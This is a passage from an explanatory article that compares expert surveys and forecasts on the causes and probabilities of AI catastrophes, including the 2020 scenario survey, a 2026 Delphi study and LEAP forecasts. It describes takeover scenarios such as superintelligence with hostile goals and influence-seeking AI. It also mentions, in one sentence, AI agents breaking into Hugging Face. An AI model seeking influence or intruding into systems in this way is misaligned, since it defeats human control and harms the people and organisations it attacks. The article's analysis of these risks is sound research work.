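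Then participants answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. No category was large:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
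| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The borders between these categories affect how many answers count toward each of the two scenarios. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate "misuse" with a respondent who fears a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could just as well be malicious use. The respondent they quote for malicious use mentions armed forces, so worries about weapons may be in that category. That respondent dismissed fears of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried about what people do with much less intelligent systems. Someone who fears that nobody can make AI follow human intentions might be counted under "alignment and control" rather than "existential risk". Fear of misaligned AI could account for up to 7% of answers, more than twice the figure in the headline.

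The percentages in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey are low largely because it asked researchers for only one worry. In that survey, 8.8% named misinformation, while 83% of researchers in the ESPAI of the same year, 2024, were seriously concerned about false information. The figures for AI with the wrong goals differed by a similar proportion, at 43% and 46% in the ESPAI and between 4% and 7% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. The two surveys reached different people and described the harms differently, so this comparison is rough, but there is little reason to think they contradict each other. Researchers could all consider an AI takeover a serious danger without any of them naming it when asked for one worry. Portfolio makes much the same point about the two surveys.

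*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, asked them which three of its 24 kinds of risk worried them most as a source of harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and then loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities, both at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Experts therefore chose weapons and cyberattacks about twice as often as chance would predict, but nearly three quarters left them out of their top three.

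Weapons ranked first in the only study here that offered them as an option. This may be because the study asked a different group of experts about a much shorter period, but the list of options probably contributed. The weapons category was also broad. The same experts also ranked risks by severity, though only within their own field, and those rankings were partly different. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity.

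Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent, much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews, which 103 researchers answered in the first nine days of October 2026. Most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and how it might affect society. But 30.4% also considered it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% considered it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% considered it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, these figures could easily be off by nine or ten points. They still show, again, that researchers can see the main danger elsewhere and take a loss of control seriously.

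The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared experts with the public in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 1,013 AI experts as more optimistic than the public but equally keen on more regulation. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Answers like these measure general outlook. An optimist and a pessimist could both think weapons are the most likely way for AI to cause a disaster and differ only on how likely a disaster is.

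### Dividing up a catastrophe

Researchers can compare routes to catastrophe directly by asking experts to assume that one has happened and say what probably caused it. This at least partly controls for severity, because every scenario must exceed the same threshold of harm. The answers are conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each cause is if a catastrophe has happened.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. This is the survey mentioned above, whose definitions of "war" and "misuse" made it hard to classify a killer drone. They sent it to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations that specialise in these subjects, including the Future of Life Institute itself. Seventy-five (56%) responded. They divided the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI among five scenarios and "other".

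Three of the scenarios involved AI systems that humans no longer control:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The name comes from a book by Nick Bostrom.
- **Influence-seeking AI.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
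- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue what people can easily measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This excludes cases in which either of the other two also happens.

The last two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The remaining options were war, misuse outside such a war, and "other".

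The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett considered the disagreement among respondents their main result. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios such low probabilities. Most respondents thought some scenarios were unlikely, but they disagreed about which ones.

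They also had little confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die), the median confidence was 2. And 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may now find it less plausible, or they may think something else would happen first.

"Other" had the highest median, but it combined several scenarios, most of which nobody had described in public. The figure suggests that many of the experts thought the published list of dangers was incomplete. It doesn't show that they considered any one omitted scenario the most likely.

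### Why the medians add up to less than 100%

Five medians between 10% and 12.5%, plus 20% for "other", come to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. The 2016 medians described earlier fell short of 100% for the same reason. A small example with three experts and three scenarios shows how this happens:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
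| Second expert | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Third expert | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Each expert is fairly sure of one scenario, giving it 80%, and doubts the other two. Most experts therefore doubt any given scenario, so its median is a doubter's estimate. The three medians add up to 70 percentage points less than each expert's total.

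If each person's answers add up to 100%, the means for all the scenarios also add up to 100%, because adding the means gives the same result as averaging each person's total.

In the actual survey, the means were between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", which adds up to about 100%, or slightly more. The total can slightly exceed 100% because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people not to give an estimate for a scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means for different scenarios can come from different people. Rounding may also contribute.

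The same effect explains why the median respondent gave the three scenarios with uncontrolled AI a total of 50%, although the separate medians for those scenarios add up to only 30% to 37.5%. The researchers added up each respondent's three answers and then took the median of those totals. In the example above, the totals for scenarios A and B are 90%, 90% and 20%, so the median total is 90%, while the separate medians for A and B add up to only 20%.

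The claim about the two most likely scenarios depends on how the scenarios are grouped. If "AI that humans no longer control" counts as one scenario, these experts gave it about half of the probability, far more than war or misuse. None of its three versions was ahead when counted separately. Even under the first grouping, the other routes have a substantial share, as the means for war, misuse and "other" add up to between 55% and 61%.

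The results are less informative about systems built to cause damage. The mean estimates for war and misuse add up to between 30% and 36%, but because of the overlaps described earlier, that total is not a probability for such systems.

### How strongly the experts disagreed

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured how far apart the answers were using the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each person's answer and the mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the scenarios, and was 13 for superintelligence.

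We can judge whether this is a lot by comparing it with the number we would get if the experts were completely polarised, with six camps of equal size each giving 100% to its own option and 0% to the other five.

1. The mean for each option is one sixth of 100%, or 16.7%.
2. One sixth of the people answered 100%, which is 83.3 points from the mean.
3. Five sixths answered 0%, which is 16.7 points from the mean.
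4. The average distance is 1/6 × 83.3 + 5/6 × 16.7, or about 28 points.

The observed deviations were therefore between about one third and two thirds of what total polarisation would produce. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%, so a typical optimist and a typical pessimist differed by a factor of four. The experts disagreed seriously, but they were far from split into six opposing camps. Answers about different scenarios were also only weakly correlated, so an expert's view of one scenario did little to predict their view of another.

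### What the division leaves open

A conditional probability doesn't include the chance that the catastrophe happens at all. Suppose two researchers give the same survey answer, that if AI causes an existential catastrophe, there is a 12% chance it will be through war. If one thinks an existential catastrophe from AI has a probability of 20%, the probability of one through war is 2.4%. If the other thinks it has a probability of 1%, the figure is 0.12%.

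The threshold was also extremely high. A cyberattack that killed a million people would not have counted, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's prospects. An expert could think, without contradiction, that misuse will cause most disasters of that size and that misaligned AI is more likely than misuse to cause extinction.

In another respect the definition was surprisingly wide, because it included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. The researchers replied that they meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in their instructions. Respondents may therefore have differed on whether to count disasters that happen for lack of advanced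 AI.

The survey is now more than six years old, and its respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. In February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still described a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Its findings also suggest that it would be hard to put Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's question to the thousands of people who answer the ESPAI. Many highly skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least about these concepts were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. If respondents were told to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, many might have to skip most of the scenarios.

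## Five-year probabilities for twenty-four kinds of harm

The 2026 Delphi study avoids two problems with the surveys of AI researchers. Its 272 participants work on AI risk, so most had presumably thought about the dangers before taking part. They also gave probabilities for harm of a stated size, whereas most earlier surveys collected ratings of concern.

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson, of MIT and the University of Queensland, ran the study between September and November 2025. They published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

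### How the study worked

The researchers recruited people in four ways. They emailed experts from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online, and approached people through professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants, about 109 or two in five, came through the form or the networks, which the researchers could not track, so it is not known how many people saw the form and did not respond.

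Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included risk managers at large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and government policymakers. Only nine said they worked for a company that develops the most advanced AI models.

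The procedure had five steps:

1. Each expert picked the kinds of risk they knew about, and rated only those. The average expert picked about eight of the 24. The most popular was lack of transparency, with 163 people, and the least popular was environmental harm, with 34.
2. For each risk they had picked, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years.
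3. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" meant that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant that they made cost-effective efforts.
4. The researchers sent back charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of them.
5. The experts could then revise their answers. Later questionnaires already contained their previous ones, so anyone who was satisfied could leave them alone.

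Of the 272 people, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Some changed their minds. One expert adjusted the scores for competition between AI developers after reading the comments and concluding that companies cutting corners on safety could cause severe disasters. Others wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates.

The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They mostly considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

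### What counts as catastrophic

The researchers defined the five levels of harm in ten areas. Three of the areas show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
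| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can undo |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to the online dashboard from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and injured nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would a pandemic that killed 50 million people or a total surveillance state. The researchers acknowledge that different types of harm at the same level may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule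 might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

Even the higher threshold is easy to reach in some categories. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, although this could happen in a future that was good overall. In another comment, an expert said that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. The scale has no $20 billion threshold, but the expert was probably adding up five years of losses, which would total $100 billion.

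The question is how likely each level of harm is "over the next 5 years", and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. So a respondent who adds up every scam until 2030 could reasonably consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagines a single enormous fraud would give a much lower number.

Reports about the study often mention only the deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* first puts the danger from AI with weapons capabilities, or from harm on a scale that "could kill millions", at one in five, and gives the full definition of catastrophe only later. The experts did not separately estimate the chance of a million deaths, which can't be higher than their figure for all catastrophes and may be much lower.

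### Which kinds of harm came out on top

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table covers only the nine risks for which the study's text gives figures, so it isn't a complete ranking. Three of the table's figures come from the trade news site PPC Land: the 17% for environmental harm, the 14% for governance failure, and the 7% for false information with mitigations. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment was calculated, because the text gives only the 8-percentage-point reduction from mitigations and the resulting 9%.

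| Kind of harm | Experts who picked it | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
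| Governance failure | 155 | 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | over 10% | 11% |

Power centralisation means that AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control the most powerful systems. Environmental harm comes mainly from the energy and materials that data centres use. False information covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category. Governance failure means that laws and oversight don't keep up with AI.

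Competitive dynamics means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems for fear of falling behind. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery calling this "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a misaligned system and it caused a catastrophe, an expert could count the same event under both competitive dynamics and misalignment. The categories on this list can therefore overlap, unlike the explanations in the 2020 survey, where the answers had to add up to 100%.

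The closest match for the Future of Life Institute's first scenario is weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, and for its second, misalignment, at about 17%. Both are among the higher figures, but the experts thought catastrophes from power centralisation and environmental harm were about as likely. Dangerous capabilities, which ranked first, could fit either scenario.

The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the experts' answers and averaging each sample, which shows how much the result depends on which experts happened to take part. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks starts at 15.1%, below the averages for all the other risks in the table except governance failure and false information (and perhaps inequality and unemployment, for which the table has no exact figure). A different panel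 of similar experts might easily have ranked the top six differently. The intervals don't allow for the possibility that experts of this kind are all too pessimistic or all too optimistic.

Each figure is a mean, so a very worried minority may have raised it considerably. Suppose that, of the 84 people who picked weapons and cyberattacks, 63 put the probability of a catastrophe at 8% and the other 21 put it at 60%. The mean would be 21%, as in the study, even though three quarters of the group gave a much lower figure. The researchers do report that the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. In the comments on governance failure, for example, one expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 40%, nearly three times the average.

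### Severity and probability give different rankings

The study's official list of the five most severe risks has dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at the top, followed by power centralisation and false information. The list omits misalignment, environmental harm and governance failure, although the experts thought each was more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. Axios mistakenly says the five stand out for their higher probabilities.

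The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity. To calculate it, they multiplied the number of each level by its probability and added up the results. Two risks can have the same mean severity and very different chances of catastrophe, as in this invented example:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 3.5 |
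| Risk B | 0% | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |

False information has nearly the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities (3.44 and 3.49) but a much smaller chance of catastrophe, so more of its mean comes from the chance of considerable damage short of catastrophe.

Averaging severity scores also treats each step on the scale as equally large, even though level 1 to level 2 is the step from a minor injury to a severe one, while level 4 to level 5 could be the step from a thousand deaths to several million. The probability of level 5 is therefore more useful for questions about catastrophes.

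### What precautions would change

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. All 24 risks still had a probability of catastrophe of at least 5%, and five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The largest drops were about ten percentage points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. The experts may consider these risks easier to reduce. The researchers point out that the drops might also be larger because these risks started higher and had further to fall, or because people are already working on them.

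Proportionally, the probability fell by 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, 44% for dangerous capabilities, and about 47% for misalignment, so higher starting points could explain most of the difference between these risks' absolute drops. The probability fell by 58% for competitive dynamics but only 29% for environmental harm. The experts apparently thought ordinary precautions would do a lot to slow a race but little to reduce data centres' energy use.

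The gap between deliberate harm and misalignment is about three or four points in both scenarios. Misalignment drops out of the group above 10% because it started lower. The experts didn't think it was harder to prevent.

It isn't clear which precautions they had in mind. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a specific budget would influence the answers too much. One participant objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody saves money on the safety of nuclear power. Another imagined that attackers and defenders would both have powerful AI and reach a kind of balance. Massive cyberattacks would still succeed, but people would get better at recovering from them, as they do in places with frequent earthquakes.

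The first scenario assumes five years without any additional measures against AI risks, and the second assumes a reasonable effort by both organisations and governments. The experts were not asked how likely each scenario is, so anyone who wants a forecast of what will happen by 2030 would have to judge that themselves.

### The experts' three biggest worries

When the experts chose their three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation at 23.5%. The panel is small enough that this lead could be due to chance. PPC Land reports 18% for misalignment, but that figure may be unreliable because PPC Land also wrongly names fraud and scams as the most common choice.

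This order differs from the order by severity partly because everyone could choose any risk here, whether or not they claimed to know about it. The researchers suggest that people may be especially aware of some risks outside their own field. They may also worry about harms the severity scale doesn't measure well. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked much higher as a concern than by severity. One expert who chose it feared a gradual loss of human judgement that would be very hard to reverse, which would be difficult to express in deaths or dollars.

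The experts' written reasons show that they also used different criteria to decide what should concern them. One left out highly probable risks that they expected laws and technical safeguards to reduce soon. Another chose harms because they were already happening. A third chose the loss of human control over decisions partly because they thought others would neglect it, and a fourth roughly combined likelihood with scale. Only the fourth method resembles a risk estimate, and even that doesn't show which scenario the expert thought most likely.

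The experts may also have favoured their own subjects. Of the 272 participants, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and at most 73 people chose that category as a top concern, so specialists could have cast all of its votes. Misalignment had 125 self-declared experts, but at most 49 people chose it, if PPC Land's figure is right. Most of its experts were therefore probably more worried about something else.

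### Can the probabilities be combined?

If 18 kinds of catastrophe each have a chance of at least 10%, the chance that at least one of them happens depends on how the risks are related. Adding the figures gives at least 180%, which can't be a probability, and the figures alone don't show that a catastrophe is almost certain.

Suppose there are 18 risks with a probability of exactly 10% each.

- **They are independent.** Each has a 90% chance of not happening, so the chance that none happens is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%.
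- **They depend on how AI develops.** Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly, in which case each catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. If it goes well, none of them can happen. Each risk still has an overall probability of 10%, because half of 20% is 10%. If things go badly, at least one of the 18 is practically certain, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost exactly 20%.
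- **They always happen together.** Either all 18 occur or none does, and the chance of at least one is 10%.

The same 18 estimates are thus compatible with an overall risk of 10%, 20% or 85%. The individual risks are certainly not independent, because one event could count as four of the 18 catastrophes. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed two million people, experts could count it under weapons and cyberattacks and under dangerous capabilities. They might also count it under governance failure if regulators could have stopped it, and under competitive dynamics if a company had released the model too early.

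The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to conclude that it is high. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure. In it, Thompson calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance in so many areas. The number of areas indicates less danger than it seems to, because splitting one risk into three overlapping categories would lengthen the list without adding any risk.

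The panel's estimates imply a 21.5% or more chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual, because that chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe.

### How firm is the ranking of deliberate harm?

Among many limitations, the researchers note that their participants are specialists in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates far below 1% for 2030, but those were for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. If these biases raise all 24 figures by a similar proportion, the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is too high, but its rank near the top is correct.

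A bias that differs between categories would affect the ranking more. Each risk had its own group of raters, and the researchers say experts may be particularly worried about their own field. The four-point gap between weapons and misalignment could reflect a difference between the two dangers, or between security specialists and alignment specialists. The question about top concerns avoids part of this problem because everyone saw the same list. Weapons and cyberattacks also ranked high there, which is some evidence that their high place is not just due to who rated them.

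The severity scale may also raise the estimates for deliberate harm. According to the researchers, an attack that crosses the threshold may be easier to imagine than a slow social change that does. Experts need little imagination for cyberattacks, because criminals already cause enormous financial losses. One participant wrote that attacks using AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the same figure that appeared in the comment about scams. If many of the 84 raters reasoned like this, the 21% is mostly an estimate of the cost of cybercrime and only a weak guide to the risk from the drone swarms and engineered viruses that people usually picture when they read about AI killing millions.

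The most serious limitation for the institute's first scenario is how broad the category is. The researchers themselves note that it includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. They kept it together because more categories would have made an already long survey exhausting. To see what this could hide, suppose the experts had rated three independent risks instead:

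| Invented subcategory | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 15% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4% |
| Autonomous weapons | 3% |
| At least one of the three | 21% |

The combined figure would be the same as in the study, but autonomous weapons, the institute's own example, would rank below all 24 of the study's risks. The published averages are just as compatible with the opposite split, in which most of the probability is on autonomous weapons.

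The figure may also leave out some deliberate harm, because some experts discussed weapons under other categories. One participant wrote in a comment on dangerous capabilities about casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine. The expert who gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe cited secret state programmes for autonomous weapons as an example. A third mentioned military targeting in a comment on discrimination.

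Finally, the estimates are about a year old. The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident involved a cyberattack, misalignment and dangerous capabilities, so it could have changed their views of all three.

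## What forecasters expect to cause large AI disasters

The Delphi experts had no record of accurate forecasts, and nearly all of them worked on AI risk. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a wider mix of experts and includes people who have predicted past events unusually well. In Wave 9 of its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members forecast how likely AI was to cause a large disaster and explained how it might happen. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

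### The panel and its questions

The institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who took part in the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, and 68 were economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and engineers who had worked on leading models. It also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

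Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. Most earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

People who worry about AI were more likely to join. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on reducing the risk of extinction, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. They gave these experts' answers less weight to correct for their overrepresentation, and the main results hardly changed. But the early surveys covered AI's progress and everyday effects, and the correction might matter more for questions about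 catastrophes.

In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each questionnaire and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, surveying the same people repeatedly may also help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

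Most questions come with rules for settling them later. In Wave 9, for example, the institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not settle the question because Anthropic had already released both.

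Forecasters can interpret a question differently even when its rules are detailed. In an earlier survey, members forecast whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. Under the rules, five mathematicians would vote on whether the help was substantial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), members with high forecasts still tended to read the phrase broadly, while those with low forecasts read it narrowly. The same could happen with a disaster "driven by" AI. If an air traffic controller trusts a faulty AI system and two planes collide, one forecaster might blame the AI and another the controller.

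The institute also pays prizes for accuracy. It grades forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

- If they report 62%, their score will be 0.38² = 0.144 if it happens and 0.62² = 0.384 if it doesn't. They can expect 0.62 × 0.144 + 0.38 × 0.384, or about 0.24.
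- If they exaggerate and report 90%, they can expect 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.81, or about 0.31.

Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The incentive is much weaker for questions about 2050, since nobody can win a prize on those for decades. The institute hopes to address this by checking whether people who do well on short-term questions also make different long-term forecasts from everyone else.

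### A disaster that kills at least fifty people

In Wave 9, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

The death threshold is much easier to reach than the damage threshold. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while $100 billion is nearly five times the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. A forecaster could consider such an event almost certain without expecting AI ever to become superintelligent or escape human control.

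The institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming it happens at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. The institute states this assumption only for the 2035 figure, but it very probably applies to both. If the 2031 figure did not assume that a disaster happens, experts would be giving a 25% chance of one by 2031 and only 31% by 2035, so the risk would have to drop sharply after 2031 for no obvious reason.

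Multiplying the conditional figures by the chance of any such event by 2050 gives these approximate probabilities:

| By | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 62% × 25% = 15.5% | 70% × 25% = 17.5% |
| 2035 | 62% × 50% = 31% | 70% × 50% = 35% |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% |

These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters give an event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and a 60%, 25% and 10% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. The medians, 62% and 25%, multiply to 15.5%, but the forecasters' own products are 12%, 15.5% and 9%, with a median of 12%.

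Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a much higher figure, possibly because their question had a lower threshold for damage. By early 2025, 135 people had answered *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. They gave a 75% chance of a malfunction that killed at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. The question required twice as many deaths as LEAP's and excluded deliberate attacks, but its threshold for damage was a hundred times lower. The forecasters were also different people, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

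### What they expect to go wrong

The causes that LEAP's forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI. In the terms used earlier, these causes fall into the following categories:

| Position | Cause | Closest category |
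|---|---|---|
| Top | Errors in critical infrastructure | Accident, or sometimes misalignment |
| Top | Cyberattacks | Misuse, or a system built to cause damage |
| Middle | Military systems | System built to cause damage |
| Lower | Transport accidents | Accident |
| Lower | Deliberate weaponisation | Misuse, or a system built to cause damage |

This ranking doesn't support the claim that the Future of Life Institute's two scenarios are the most likely. Autonomous weapons, the institute's example of the first scenario, rank in the middle. The second scenario, in which a system with a beneficial aim finds a destructive method, isn't listed as a separate cause. Some forecasters may have had it in mind when they wrote about infrastructure. For example, an AI told to cut a power company's costs might switch off the supply to a hospital, which could count as an infrastructure error. But an ordinary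 software fault could also switch off the supply, and that would fit neither scenario.

The ranking also depends on how the causes are grouped. Cyberattacks, weaponisation and most military uses are deliberate, so together they might rank above accidents. We can't add them up to check, because the institute's summary of the survey gives no percentages for these causes and one forecaster may have named several.

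LEAP collects forecasters' reasons in a text box beside each forecasting question. In the first three surveys, the experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and the superforecasters' were often longer. The institute usually compares the arguments of people with high and low forecasts. In its report on the second survey, it says that "many", "several" or "a few" respondents made a point, without giving exact numbers. Its ranking of disaster causes is similarly informal.

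Even an exact count would show how many people thought of a cause, which is different from how likely they considered it. Suppose ten forecasters explain their answers, and those who don't name a cause give it no chance at all:

| Cause | Forecasters who name it | Probability each of them gives it | Average across all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 8 | 10% | 8% |
| Military systems | 3 | 50% | 15% |

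Infrastructure errors would come first by number of mentions, although the group considers military systems almost twice as likely to cause a disaster.

Forecasters may also mention a cause because it has been in the news, or leave one out because it seems too obvious to need explaining. The institute's prizes for good explanations could also affect what they write about. In the first survey's question about AI's limitations, the institute told members that they were likely to win a prize for an important point that few others had mentioned. If forecasters expect the same when they write about disasters, some will look for unusual causes.

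The ranking is still evidence that many forecasters think first of infrastructure failures and cyberattacks when they consider disasters of this scale. To find out which causes they consider most likely, the institute could ask them to assume that the event has happened and divide 100% among the possible causes, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did in 2020 for existential catastrophes.

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

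The institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause this under two assumptions about how capable it becomes by 2030. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
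|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

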